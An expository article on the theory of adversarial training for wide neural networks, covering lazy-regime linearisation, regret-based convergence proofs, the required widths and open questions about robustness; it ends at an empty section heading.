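# Convergence guarantees for adversarial training of overparameterized neural networks

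## Robust loss, wide networks and the lazy regime

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network misclassifies them. The method repeatedly attacks every training input using the current network, then updates the weights on the attacked inputs. In practice, this drives the loss on the attacked training set to a low value if the network is wide enough. The reason isn't obvious, because the loss is not convex in the weights, so gradient descent could stall at a bad point, and the attacked inputs change at every step in response to the weights.

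Since 2019, a few theorems have shown that adversarial training succeeds for very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. Their proofs mostly use techniques from an earlier theory of ordinary training, but differ from it in one place.

### Two losses and a training loop

Take n training examples (x_i, y_i), where each input x_i is a list of d numbers, and write f(x; W) for the output of a network with weights W. An attacker may replace x_i by any point of the perturbation ball B(x_i, ρ), the set of inputs within distance ρ of x_i. A loss function ℓ measures how far an output lies from the correct label. The *robust training loss* averages the worst case over the training set:

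L_rob(W) = (1/n) Σ_i max over x′ in B(x_i, ρ) of ℓ(f(x′; W), y_i)

For a network of realistic size nobody can compute that maximum exactly, so training uses an attack: a procedure A that takes the weights and an input and returns some point of the ball. The usual choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps on the input to raise the loss and projects back into the ball after each one. The *surrogate loss* is the average loss on whatever the attack finds:

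L_A(W) = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(f(A(W, x_i); W), y_i)

In *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) define the two losses this way and let A be any procedure, including one that returns the input unchanged, in which case the surrogate loss is the ordinary training loss. The surrogate loss never exceeds the robust training loss, whatever the attack, and may be far below it if the attack is weak.

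The training loop, as Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, write it out, is short:

1. Draw the initial weights W_0 at random.
2. At step t, run the attack on every training input: x̃_i = A(W_t, x_i).
3. Take one gradient step on the weights to lower the average of ℓ(f(x̃_i; W), y_i), holding the attacked inputs x̃_i fixed.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new weights.

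Step 3 ignores how the attacked input x̃_i depends on the weights. A full derivative of the surrogate loss would include a term for how the attack shifts as the weights change, but the algorithm drops it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which popularised the min-max form of adversarial training, justifies this omission with Danskin's theorem. If the loss is continuously differentiable in the weights and x̃_i is an exact maximiser, then the negative gradient at x̃_i, if nonzero, is a descent direction for the robust loss.

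Neither condition quite holds, since ReLU networks aren't differentiable everywhere and PGD may miss the maximum. The paper argues that the conclusion still holds in practice and supports this with experiments. But even if both conditions held, a descent direction only means that a small enough step lowers the loss. Training could still stall at a high loss.

### A wide network and its linearisation

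Most of the theory concerns one small architecture, the two-layer ReLU network

f(x; W) = (1/√m) Σ_s a_s σ(w_s·x), with s running from 1 to m.

Here σ(z) = max(z, 0) is the ReLU function and m is the width, the number of hidden neurons. Each w_s is a vector of d weights initialized from a standard Gaussian distribution. Each a_s is a random sign, +1 or −1, that stays fixed during training. Inputs have unit length. The network has m·d trainable weights and is *overparameterized* when m·d is much larger than n.

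For a given input, a neuron is either on (w_s·x ≥ 0) and passes w_s·x through, or off and contributes nothing. Write w_s,0 for the initial weights. If no neuron switches between on and off, the output is exactly linear in the weights:

f_lin(x; W) = f(x; W_0) + (1/√m) Σ_s a_s 1{w_s,0·x ≥ 0} (w_s − w_s,0)·x

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is the *linearised network*, the first-order expansion around initialisation. It is linear in W but still quite nonlinear in x, because the on/off pattern depends on x.

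The gradient of the output with respect to w_s is (1/√m) a_s 1{w_s·x ≥ 0} x. The *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) of two inputs is the inner product of their full weight gradients, and since a_s² = 1 it comes to

K(x, x′) = (x·x′) × (the fraction of neurons that are on for both x and x′).

With infinitely many Gaussian neurons, this fraction converges to a fixed value. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) gives the resulting kernel in closed form as K(x, x′) = (x·x′)(π − arccos(x·x′))/(2π). Under this kernel, an input has similarity 1/2 with itself, 1/6 with an input 60 degrees away, and 0 with a perpendicular input. A gradient step that raises the output at x′ raises the output at x in proportion to K(x, x′).

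Every kernel K defines a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), made of weighted sums Σ_j c_j K(z_j, x) and their limits. The *RKHS norm* measures the size of these functions, and for a weighted sum its square is Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j K(z_i, z_j). For the linearised network, a function's norm is the smallest total distance the weights must move to change the output from zero to that function. Arora and colleagues prove a version of this for trained networks. If the initial weights are small and the width is large, gradient descent on labels y moves the weights by at most about √(yᵀK⁻¹y) in total, where K is now the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs.

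The formula gives a large movement when the function must change its value over a short distance. For two training points with opposite labels, +1 and −1, the movement is about 2.4 if they lie 60 degrees apart and about 26 if they lie one degree apart. With equal labels, points one degree apart need a movement of only 1.4. A robust classifier has to keep its label constant across one ball and change it before the next, which shortens the distance available for the change.

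### When training is lazy

In *lazy* training, the weights stay so close to initialisation that the network and its linearisation remain nearly the same throughout. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) defines the lazy regime for the network above as the set of weights in which every neuron's weight vector is within C_0/√m of its initial value, for some constant C_0.

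Suppose, for illustration, that d = 1,000, m = 10,000 and C_0 = 4. An initial weight vector has length about √1,000 ≈ 31.6, and each may move by up to 4/√10,000 = 0.04, or roughly one part in 800. But if every neuron moves that far in the direction that raises the output at x, each of the roughly 5,000 neurons that are on adds 0.04/100, and the output rises by about 2, enough to change it from −1 to +1. A neuron can switch between on and off at x only if w_s,0·x started within 0.04 of zero, as it does for about 3% of them. The switches can therefore change the linear prediction by at most about 0.13, and this error shrinks like 1/√m as the width m grows.

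The linear approximation depends on the factor 1/√m in front of the sum. If the factor were 1/m, each active neuron would have to move by 4 instead of 0.04 to produce the same change. Since w_s,0·x is typically about 1 in size, a large share of the neurons could then switch on or off, and the approximation would fail.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, turned this into a general criterion. For squared loss, training is lazy when

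(distance from initial outputs to targets) × (size of the second derivative) / (size of the first derivative)²

is much smaller than 1, with both derivatives taken in the weights at initialisation. Multiply the model's output by a factor α and the second derivative grows by α while the squared first derivative grows by α². So the ratio falls like 1/α, provided the initial output stays near zero. For two-layer networks with a factor α(m) in front of the sum, they bound the ratio by a quantity of order 1/√m + 1/(m·α(m)). With α(m) = 1/√m this vanishes as the width grows. With α(m) = 1/m it does not, and the network approaches a different limit, the mean-field limit, in which neurons really travel.

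So width alone doesn't make training lazy. Width isn't necessary either, since almost any smooth model becomes lazy if one scales up its output and initializes that output at zero.

### The convergence proof for ordinary training

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, gave the cleanest version of the standard argument, for the two-layer network above with squared loss. They track the n outputs on the training inputs and leave the weights in the background. Let u be the vector of those outputs and y the vector of labels. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the chain rule gives

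du/dt = K(t)(y − u)

where K(t) is the n × n kernel matrix at time t. The squared error then changes at the rate −2(y − u)ᵀK(t)(y − u), which is at most −2λ_min(K(t)) ‖y − u‖², with λ_min the smallest eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue stays above a positive constant, the error falls geometrically to zero. Nonconvexity never enters.

The proof still needs a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the network's kernel matrix during training. Du and colleagues show that λ_0, the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel matrix, is positive as long as no two training inputs are parallel. At initialisation, a wide network's kernel matrix is close to the infinite-width one. It stays close, with smallest eigenvalue at least λ_0/2, as long as no neuron moves farther than a distance of order λ_0/n², because then few neurons switch between active and inactive. While the error falls geometrically,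 each neuron moves a total distance of at most order n/(√m·λ_0).

Small movement keeps the eigenvalue large, which makes the error fall fast, which keeps the movement small. A proof by contradiction avoids the apparent circularity. If the network is wide enough that the second distance is smaller than the first, no neuron can be the first to cross the limit. Comparing the two distances gives a width of order n⁶/λ_0⁴, ignoring the failure probability. For 1,000 training examples, the n⁶ factor is 10¹⁸.

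The theorem's rate is also pessimistic, so it establishes that training succeeds but gives little information about how fast. Arora and colleagues split the error along the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix and showed that each component shrinks at a speed set by its own eigenvalue. The bound with λ_0 describes only the slowest component. In *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, Marreddy and Liu (2026) plotted the classical bound for a five-layer convolutional network on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The bound was almost flat while the actual loss dropped quickly. They found that real labels have very little weight on the slow eigenvectors, with the squared projection onto each eigenvector shrinking roughly like the square of its eigenvalue.

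### Where the proof breaks under attack

Everything above concerns n outputs at n fixed inputs. In adversarial training the inputs move. Write ũ_i for the output at the attacked input x̃_i. Its rate of change has two parts:

dũ_i/dt = Σ_j K(x̃_i, x̃_j)(y_j − ũ_j) + ∇_x f(x̃_i)·dx̃_i/dt

The earlier argument handles the first part. The second part comes from the attack, and increasing the width does not make it small. It vanishes if the attack is an exact maximiser that varies smoothly, which is a form of Danskin's theorem. For a heuristic attack, nothing bounds it, and the derivative may not exist.

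A tiny change in the weights can make an attack jump from one peak of the loss to another. Suppose the loss over one ball has a peak of 0.2 on the left and a peak of 0.9 on the right, and slopes very slightly up to the right at the centre, where PGD starts. PGD then climbs to the higher peak. If a tiny weight update reverses the slope, PGD climbs left instead, and the surrogate loss on that example drops from 0.9 to 0.2, although the robust loss has hardly changed. The next update may raise the surrogate loss again. Gao and colleagues point out that the surrogate loss need not be continuous in the weights, so the usual guarantee that a large loss comes with a large, useful gradient has no analogue here.

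Analysing the robust loss directly does not avoid this problem. The loss is continuous, but it depends on the network's output everywhere in n balls rather than being a smooth function of n outputs. Where two points in a ball tie for the highest loss, a step that lowers the loss at one may raise it at the other. The old proof could handle this only by including all the competing points in the kernel matrix, and nearby points make that matrix almost singular. In the two-point example, the smallest eigenvalue is 1/3 at 60 degrees and about 0.003 at one degree. Since the width bound contains 1/λ_0⁴, this change alone multiplies the required width by nearly 200 million, and the bound goes to infinity as the angle goes to zero.

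The linearisation is also a problem because the usual theory shows only that it is accurate with high probability at any fixed input, while an attacker can search the whole ball for an input where it fails. Zhang and colleagues observe that extending this probability bound to all inputs would require a width exponential in d. A convergence proof for adversarial training therefore needs a different approach, and Gao and colleagues found one in online learning, which studies a learner that faces a new loss function at every round.

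### Four questions that are easy to confuse

The convergence theorems bear most directly on optimisation, that is, on whether training reaches a low surrogate loss. Their guarantees cover only the attack used in training, as Gao and colleagues say.

A low surrogate loss does not imply a low robust training loss, because the attack may have missed the worst perturbations. Lazy training can reach a low robust loss only if some network near initialisation fits the perturbation balls around all the training inputs at once, and the existence of such a network has to be proved.

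Wang and colleagues define the robust error as the probability that a fresh example from the data distribution has an allowed perturbation that the network misclassifies. A network can do well on every attacked training input and still have high robust error. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, a 2026 paper on wide networks in the kernel regime, cites a 2025 result by Fu and Wang that prolonged adversarial training eventually degrades robustness.

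The lazy regime may not describe networks used in practice. Chizat and colleagues trained widened versions of two standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 without adversarial attacks, once normally and once with the output scaled up enough to make training lazy. VGG-11 reached 89.7% test accuracy normally and 61.7% when lazy; ResNet reached 91.0% and 56.7%. Part of the gap comes from optimisation, since the lazy VGG-11 fitted only 61% of its own training data. They also mention a specially designed linearised network that reached 77.4%, still well below the ordinary networks.

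## Why gradient descent matches the best robust network near initialisation

Gao and colleagues do not try to show that the loss falls at every step. Instead they compare the trained network with a fixed one. Take a ball of weight settings around initialisation and pick any network W* inside it. If the network is wide enough and training runs long enough, then at some step t

L_A(W_t) ≤ L_rob(W*) + ε

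The left side is the surrogate loss of the trained network, and the right side is the robust training loss of the comparison network. Since W* can be any network in the ball, it can be the best one. This proof does not show whether the best one has a low robust loss.

Zhang and colleagues later extended the same argument to ordinary two-layer ReLU networks, with fewer restrictions on training. The argument requires that, inside the ball, the network be close to linear in its weights at every input an attack could produce. The loss on the attacked inputs is then nearly convex in the weights, whatever the attack does, and a short online-learning calculation gives the inequality.

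### Linearity at every allowed input

An attack can search the perturbation balls for an input where the linearisation fails, so the proof needs a single random draw of the initial weights for which the linearisation holds at all inputs and all weights in the ball around initialisation.

Zhang and colleagues use a two-layer ReLU network with a fixed bias b_s in each neuron:

f(x; W) = Σ_s a_s σ(w_s·x + b_s)

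The initial weights and biases are Gaussian with variance 1/m, and each a_s is +m^(−1/3) or −m^(−1/3) at random. For a given input, the value w_s·x + b_s inside a neuron is typically of size 1/√m. Each weight vector may move by up to R/m^(2/3), where R sets the size of the ball.

For a single input x, a neuron can switch between on and off only if its initial value at x lies within R/m^(2/3) of zero. This band is narrow compared with the typical size of an initial value, 1/√m, so only about a fraction R/m^(1/6) of the neurons start inside it. Each neuron that switches adds an error of order m^(−1/3) × R/m^(2/3) = R/m. With about m × R/m^(1/6) such neurons, the total error is of order R²/m^(1/6).

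The initial weights alone determine which neurons lie in the band. So if few enough neurons lie in it, the approximation at x holds simultaneously for every W in the ball, including the W that training produces, which depends on the initial weights.

The approximation can fail at x in two ways. First, too many neurons may start in the band. Their count is a sum of m independent yes/no events, so it exceeds its expected order of magnitude with probability only exp(−Ω(m^(5/6))), where Ω(·) means "at least a constant times". Second, the initial output f(x; W_0) may be too far from zero. Zhang and colleagues leave this output out of their linearised network, so it must be small. It is a sum of m terms with random signs, and its typical size is m^(−1/3). To exceed m^(−1/6), it must be about m^(1/6) standard deviations from zero, which happens with probability exp(−Ω(m^(1/3))). This is the larger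 of the two probabilities, so it determines how often the approximation fails at x.

There are infinitely many inputs, so adding up the failure probability at each one gives no useful bound. The standard remedy is a *net*, a finite set of points such that every input is close to one of them. If a net has N points and the approximation fails at each with probability p, it fails somewhere on the net with probability at most N·p. Zhang and colleagues use a net in which every input is within 1/m of some point. In d dimensions that requires roughly m^d points, so p has to be far smaller than m^(−d).

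Earlier papers on ordinary training had proved failure probabilities of the form exp(−poly(log m)), which are small enough for n fixed inputs. The net, however, has exp(d ln m) points. If the failure probability is exp(−(ln m)²), for example, its product with the number of points is small only if ln m exceeds d. The width must then be at least e^d, or about 10^434 for d = 1,000. With a failure probability of exp(−m^(1/3)), the condition becomes m^(1/3) > d ln m. If all constants equal 1, a width of about 3×10^13 is enough for d = 1,000, and the required width grows like d³ up to logarithms.

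At width m = 10^15, for example, the net has about 10^15,000 points. The older bound on the failure probability at each point is 10^(−518), which is too weak because multiplying it by the number of points gives a total far above 1. The newer bound is about 10^(−43,429), which keeps the total below 10^(−28,000).

We still need to bound the error at inputs between net points. When x moves by at most 1/m, the network's output changes by at most order 1/m^(1/3) + R/m. The linearised network isn't continuous in x, because it jumps wherever a neuron's initial on/off state changes. A neuron can change state over such a short distance only if its initial value lies within about 1/m of zero, which is true of about √m of the m neurons. Each contributes a jump of at most R/m, so together they contribute at most order R/√m. These errors are no larger than R²/m^(1/6), which is therefore the error for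 all inputs.

Halving this error takes 64 times the width. With R = 10 and constants equal to 1, an error of 0.1 requires m = 10^18. The error shrinks this slowly partly because of the output factor m^(−1/3). A smaller factor would make the initial output smaller, but the neurons would then have to move farther to produce the same change in the output, and more of them would switch. Zhang and colleagues report that the exponent 1/3 gives the best bound their argument allows. For two-layer networks, Gao and colleagues avoid the trade-off by starting the neurons in pairs with equal weights and opposite signs, so the initial output is zero.

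For deep ReLU networks, Gao and colleagues cover the space between net points by treating a change in the input as a change in the weights. For a single neuron with weights w and a unit input x, let x′ be a nearby input and set

w̃ = w + (w·(x′ − x)) x

Then w̃·x = w·x′, so the neuron with weights w has the same value at x′ as the neuron with weights w̃ has at x. In the first trained layer of a deep network, this means that any statement about the fixed input x that holds for all weights in a slightly enlarged ball also covers all inputs near x. Earlier work on deep networks had proved such statements for fixed inputs. Gao and colleagues take a net with spacing R/√m. They need a width of about d^(3/2), up to logarithms and factors of R and H, to make the total failure probability small, and their theorem requires d².

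For a two-layer network with a smooth activation, the proof does not need a net. Gao and colleagues call an activation smooth if its derivative σ′ changes by at most a constant times the change in its argument. The squared ReLU is smooth, but ReLU is not, because its derivative jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. For a smooth activation, the network's weight gradients at W and W′ differ by at most order ‖W − W′‖/√m at every unit input. This bound holds with certainty, so nets and tail probabilities are needed only to handle the kink in ReLU.

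### An attack as a sequence of losses

In each round of online learning, the learner chooses before an adversary reveals the loss function. *Regret* is the learner's average loss over all rounds minus the average loss of the best single choice in hindsight. *Online Learning* (2019), a textbook, opens with a game in which the learner guesses a number between 0 and 1 each round, the adversary then reveals its own number, and the loss is the squared difference. A learner who always guesses the mean of the past numbers has a regret of at most (4 + 4 ln T)/T after T rounds, however the adversary picks its numbers. After 10,000 rounds that is about 0.004.

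The bound holds even if the adversary sees each guess before it picks its number. In adversarial training, the attack likewise uses the current weights W_t.

To translate adversarial training into this game, write x̃_i,t for the attacked version of x_i at step t and define

L_t(W) = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(f(x̃_i,t; W), y_i)

where the attacked inputs stay fixed while W varies. If f is linear in W and ℓ is convex in the network's output, then L_t is convex in W. The attack affects which convex function comes up in each round and nothing else. At the current weights, L_t(W_t) equals the surrogate loss L_A(W_t).

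The training loop computes the exact gradient of L_t at W_t, although this is only part of the derivative of the surrogate loss. The argument also holds if the attack jumps between peaks, because this only changes the next round's loss function, and the online learning bound allows any sequence of loss functions.

### The regret bound, line by line

*Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) credits gradient descent in this setting to Zinkevich. Let g_t be the gradient of L_t at W_t and let η be the step size. The update is W_{t+1} = W_t − η g_t. Let W* be any comparison network, let D be the distance from W_0 to W*, and let G be an upper bound on the length of every g_t.

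Expand the squared distance to the comparison network after one step:

‖W_{t+1} − W*‖² = ‖W_t − W*‖² − 2η g_t·(W_t − W*) + η²‖g_t‖²

A convex function lies above its tangents, so

L_t(W_t) − L_t(W*) ≤ g_t·(W_t − W*)

Solve the first line for g_t·(W_t − W*) and substitute it into the second:

L_t(W_t) − L_t(W*) ≤ (‖W_t − W*‖² − ‖W_{t+1} − W*‖²)/(2η) + η‖g_t‖²/2

Now add this up over the T steps t = 0, …, T − 1. Each squared distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first, which is D², and the last, which only helps. Therefore

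Σ_t (L_t(W_t) − L_t(W*)) ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

Divide by T and choose η = D/(G√T), which makes the two terms equal:

(1/T) Σ_t L_t(W_t) ≤ (1/T) Σ_t L_t(W*) + DG/√T

The remaining step brings in the robust loss. L_t(W*) is the loss of the comparison network on inputs that the attack picked in order to fool a different network, W_t. Each of those inputs still lies in the perturbation ball of its training example, so the comparison network's loss there cannot exceed its largest loss anywhere in the ball. Averaged over the examples, this gives L_t(W*) ≤ L_rob(W*) at every step, and so

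(1/T) Σ_t L_A(W_t) ≤ L_rob(W*) + DG/√T

The smallest of T numbers is at most their average, so at least one step satisfies the inequality at the start of this section with ε = DG/√T.

Suppose the comparison network lies at distance 5 from initialisation, gradients have length at most 1, and the target is ε = 0.1. Setting 5/√T = 0.1 gives T = 2,500 steps, with step size 0.1. The bound is then the sum of 0.05 for the distance the weights have to cover and 0.05 for overshooting. A step size ten times smaller or larger raises the bound after 2,500 steps to 0.505. Halving ε takes four times as many steps. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* shows that if T is not known in advance, steps that shrink like 1/√t give a bound of the same form with a larger constant.

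Training does not use W*. The bound holds for every candidate W* at once, so if a good network exists near initialisation, gradient descent does almost as well.

The bound also contains no kernel matrix, so the tiny eigenvalues that nearby inputs produce are not an obstacle. Those eigenvalues matter when fitting arbitrary labels at every input. The regret argument requires only one network that does well on the actual labels, and points in the same ball share a label.

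The price is a slower rate. Standard proofs give a loss that falls geometrically, while here the gap shrinks like 1/√T.

### Three theorems

A real network is only nearly linear, so the tangent inequality in the second line holds up to an error. The three theorems differ mainly in how they control that error and how they keep the weights inside the region where it is small. All three require the loss to be convex in the network's output and to change by at most a constant times the change in the output. Gao and colleagues note that their deep-network theorem covers cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and that slight changes to the proof would handle squared error.

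Their Theorem 4.1 concerns a fully connected ReLU network with H trained layers, each an m × m weight matrix, between a fixed first layer and a fixed output layer. The ball contains all weights for which each layer lies within R/√m of its initial value, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes. After every gradient step, the algorithm projects the weights back onto this ball. (This projection acts on the weights. The projection inside a PGD attack acts on the inputs.) If, up to constants,

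m ≥ max(R^9 H^16/ε^7, d²)

and training runs for about R²H²/ε² steps, then with high probability the lowest surrogate loss along the way is within ε of the lowest robust training loss in the ball.

For R = 10, H = 2 and ε = 0.1, with all constants set to 1, the first term is 10^9 × 65,536 × 10^7, or about 7×10^20 neurons per layer. Each trained layer would then have about 4×10^41 weights. Training would take only 40,000 steps.

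The width requirement has large exponents because the loss is only nearly convex, with an error of order R^(4/3) H^(5/2) √(log m)/m^(1/6). Solving for the width m that makes this error smaller than ε raises each factor to the sixth power. This gives R^8 H^15/ε^6 times a power of log m, and the theorem adds one to each exponent to cover the logarithm. Doubling the depth H therefore multiplies the required width by 2^16, or 65,536. Gao and colleagues concede that in their analysis extra depth can only hurt.

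Theorem 5.1 in the same paper covers two-layer networks with a smooth activation and needs no projection. The ball has radius R in Euclidean distance between weights. Curvature contributes an error of order R²/√m, so a width m of order R⁴/ε² is enough. For R = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is one million neurons.

Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 5.2 covers the two-layer ReLU network described above, also without projection. With probability at least 1 − exp(−Ω(m^(1/3))) over the initial weights, for every W* whose weight vectors each lie within R/m^(2/3) of their initial values,

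(1/T) Σ_t L_A(W_t) ≤ L_rob(W*) + ε

after T of order R²/ε² steps with step size of order ε/m^(1/3). These settings follow directly from the regret bound. A total distance of at most R/m^(1/6) and a gradient length of at most m^(1/6) multiply to DG = R, and R/√T = ε gives the number of steps. The width is polynomial in n, R and 1/ε, and the uniform linearisation also needs it to be polynomial in d.

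| Theorem | Network | Projection of weights | Width for R = 10, ε = 0.1 | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 4.1 | deep ReLU (here H = 2) | yes | 7×10^20 | 40,000 |
| Gao and colleagues, 5.1 | two-layer, smooth activation | no | 10^6 | 10,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 5.2 | two-layer ReLU | no | 10^72 | 10,000 |

The table sets all constants to 1 and omits the requirements that depend on d. Its numbers indicate how the bounds scale, but they don't estimate the width adversarial training actually needs.

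These widths do not depend explicitly on the perturbation radius ρ, because the linearisation holds for all unit inputs, however far an attack moves them. Gao and colleagues' two conditions also do not depend explicitly on the number of training examples n. Both quantities affect the width through R. With more examples or larger perturbations, a network with low robust loss may lie farther from initialisation, so the ball has to be larger, and the required width grows like R⁴ in one theorem and R⁹ in the other.

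In Zhang and colleagues' proof, the required width m also depends directly on the number of examples, n. Training follows the gradient of the real network, while the regret calculation uses the gradient of the linearised one. These gradients differ for neurons that switch at any of the n attacked inputs, which may be a fraction n/m^(1/8) of all neurons. For this fraction to be small, m has to exceed n⁸, which is 10^24 for 1,000 examples.

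### Keeping the weights in the ball

*A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014) proves the DG√T bound on total regret for plain gradient descent on convex losses without restricting the iterates, so no projection is needed. In adversarial training, however, the losses are nearly convex only in a neighbourhood of the initial weights, and the tangent inequality may fail if the weights leave it.

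Projection solves this by forcing the weights to stay in a convex set around the initialisation. The derivation still holds because projecting onto a convex set never moves a point farther from any point in the set. The first line of the calculation becomes an inequality in the right direction, and the later steps are unchanged.

In practice, nobody projects the weights back into a ball around initialisation during training. Gao and colleagues conjecture that this projection is unnecessary, and they prove it for smooth two-layer networks. In the regret derivation, apart from small errors due to step size and curvature, the squared distance to W* can grow in a given step only if the surrogate loss is already close to or below L_rob(W*). Suppose the weights leave the ball of radius 3R around initialisation. Since W* lies within R of initialisation, the distance to W* has grown from at most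 R to at least 2R, so its square has at least quadrupled. Over the whole run, curvature errors can multiply the squared distance by at most about e ≈ 2.72, so the rest of the growth must come from steps at which the surrogate loss had come within ε of the target. The weights therefore either stay in the larger ball, where the regret bound applies, or leave it only after training has reached the target loss to within ε.

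Zhang and colleagues use a cruder argument that requires a wider network. No neuron's gradient is longer than m^(−1/3), so even if every step pushed a neuron in the same direction, the neuron would move at most ηT/m^(1/3), or about R²/(ε m^(2/3)). This is R/ε times the radius they allow the comparison network, a factor of 100 for R = 10 and ε = 0.1. Their linearisation holds for movement up to m^(−5/8). The exponents 2/3 and 5/8 differ by only 1/24, so the condition is m^(1/24) ≥ R²/ε, or m ≥ (R²/ε)^24. For the same R and ε, this gives the 10^72 in the table. Doubling R multiplies the required width by 2^48, nearly 300 trillion.

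For deep ReLU networks, Gao and colleagues keep the projection. They believe smooth activations would let them drop it from the deep-network proof too, but they don't prove this.

### Which network, and against which attack

The theorems guarantee that some network in the training run has a low surrogate loss, or that the loss is low on average over the run, but not that the final network's loss is low. In practice this is a mild limitation, because the training loop computes the surrogate loss at every step and one can keep the weights with the lowest recorded value. Since the loss is never negative, Zhang and colleagues' average bound also implies that at least half of the iterates have a surrogate loss of at most 2(L_rob(W*) + ε).

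The restriction to the attack used in training is more serious, because the proof doesn't require the attack to be strong. It requires only that the attacked inputs lie in the perturbation balls, which is also true of an "attack" that returns every input unchanged. In that case, the theorem guarantees that ordinary training reaches a loss on the unperturbed inputs within ε of the best robust loss in the ball around the initialisation, which is true but doesn't show that the trained network is robust.

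A weak attack makes the inequality easier to satisfy because, for given weights, it lowers the left side, L_A(W_t), and leaves the right side unchanged. Suppose a comparison network has robust loss 0.05 and ε = 0.1. The theorem then guarantees that the surrogate loss reaches 0.15, whether training uses a twenty-step PGD attack or a one-step attack. The guarantee for the twenty-step attack is stronger, because twenty steps find worse inputs, but the theorem doesn't measure how much stronger.

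One could measure it by the attack's shortfall. Let τ be the difference L_rob(W_t) − L_A(W_t) at the chosen weights. Then

L_rob(W_t) ≤ L_rob(W*) + ε + τ

With an exact attack, τ is zero and the theorem bounds the robust loss itself. With τ = 0.02 in the example, the robust loss is at most 0.17. But neither paper bounds τ for PGD, and τ can change during training. Gradient descent directly minimises the loss only at the inputs the attack finds. If the loss became flat around the training inputs, with high peaks farther out in the balls, a PGD attack starting at the centre would have almost no slope to follow. The surrogate loss would then be low and τ large, so the theorem would still hold but wouldn't guarantee a low robust loss.

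Running a stronger attack after training can reveal such a gap but cannot rule one out, since any attack gives only a lower bound on the robust loss. Verification methods compute an upper bound. Gao and colleagues remark that their analysis extends to training on these upper bounds. The comparison step would then presumably need a network near initialisation with low *certified* loss, which is a stronger requirement than low robust loss.

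Gao and colleagues list protection against attacks not used in training as an open problem. In April 2026, *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* still called theoretical understanding of adversarial robustness limited, even for networks in the kernel regime.

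## Whether a robust network exists near initialisation

The regret bound implies that adversarial training does almost as well as the best robust network in a ball around initialisation. This gives a low loss only if some network with weights close to their random initial values outputs roughly the label y_i at every point of the perturbation ball around x_i, for all n examples at once.

This would be easy if the weights could go anywhere. For unit-length inputs, the inner product z = x_i·x measures how close x is to the training input x_i. Suppose z is at least b for every point in the ball around x_i and at most a for every point in the other balls, with a < b. Two ReLU neurons then produce a ramp,

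(σ(z − a) − σ(z − b))/(b − a)

which equals 1 on the ball around x_i and 0 on all the others. Multiply one such ramp per training example by its label, add them up, and the result is a network with 2n neurons and zero robust training loss. For 50,000 examples that is 100,000 neurons. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) likewise concludes that an overparameterized ReLU network of reasonable size can reach 100% robust training accuracy, and *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) finds infinitely many deep ReLU networks with zero adversarial training error when the perturbation radius is small enough.

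The regret bound can't use the ramp network, because each of the ramp network's neurons points exactly at a training input, while neurons near initialisation keep almost the same random directions they had initially. A network near initialisation therefore has to build its ramps from neurons that point in arbitrary directions, which is why the widths are large.

### Assuming a robust function in the kernel's space

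Gao and colleagues start from an assumption about the infinitely wide network. Their Assumption 5.2 is that for every ε > 0, the function space of the neural tangent kernel contains a function f with

|f(x′) − y_i| ≤ ε for every example i and every x′ in its perturbation ball.

There is a good argument that a robust network exists near initialisation. If balls with different labels don't touch, some continuous function fits all of them. Some kernels are *universal*, meaning their function space contains functions arbitrarily close to every continuous function. Gao and colleagues note that one can check this property for a large class of activation functions.

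A reviewer of Gao and colleagues' 2019 NeurIPS paper questioned whether a robust network was likely to exist near initialisation, and asked for a clearer account of how much depended on this assumption. Universality guarantees that a robust function exists, but it doesn't limit the function's norm, which determines how far the weights have to move. Wang and colleagues later gave a reason to doubt that a small movement is enough, since one gradient step on the input can fool lazily trained networks of moderate width.

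Under this assumption, Theorem 5.2 converts f into a network in three steps. The misfit of f accounts for at most a third of the allowed error, step 1 for another third, and steps 2 and 3 together for the rest.

1. Replace f by a function of the form h(x) = ∫ c(w)·x σ′(w·x) dw. Here c(w) is a vector that describes how neurons with initial weights w should move. Finite sums of kernel functions have this form, so h can come as close to f as needed. The size of h is the largest value of ‖c(w)‖/p_0(w), where p_0 is the Gaussian density of the initial weights.
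2. Replace the integral by an average over the neurons that the random initialisation happened to draw. This is a *random feature* approximation. With probability 99%, its error at the worst input on the sphere is at most about (size of h) × (2√d + 3)/√(m/2), up to a constant.
3. Move the real network's weights accordingly. Each neuron moves at most (size of h)/(2√m), so the total distance R is half the size of h. The network's curvature adds an error of order R²/√m.

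Suppose h has size 20, so that R = 10, and set d = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and all constants to 1. Keeping the sum of the sampling and curvature errors below 0.033 then requires about 3.5 billion neurons. Nearly all of these are needed to control the sampling error, since the curvature error alone would require only 9 million. The theorem gives the width as order R⁴/ε², which treats the input dimension as a constant.

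R depends on the data, the perturbation balls and ε, but not on the width m. If R grew with m, the condition m ≥ R⁴/ε² might never hold. Corollary 5.1 combines this theorem with the regret bound for two-layer networks. With a width of order R⁴/ε² and a step size of order ε, gradient descent reaches a surrogate loss of at most ε after about R²/ε² steps, with probability 0.99. The corollary gives no value for R.

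### Why the explicit width is exponential in the dimension

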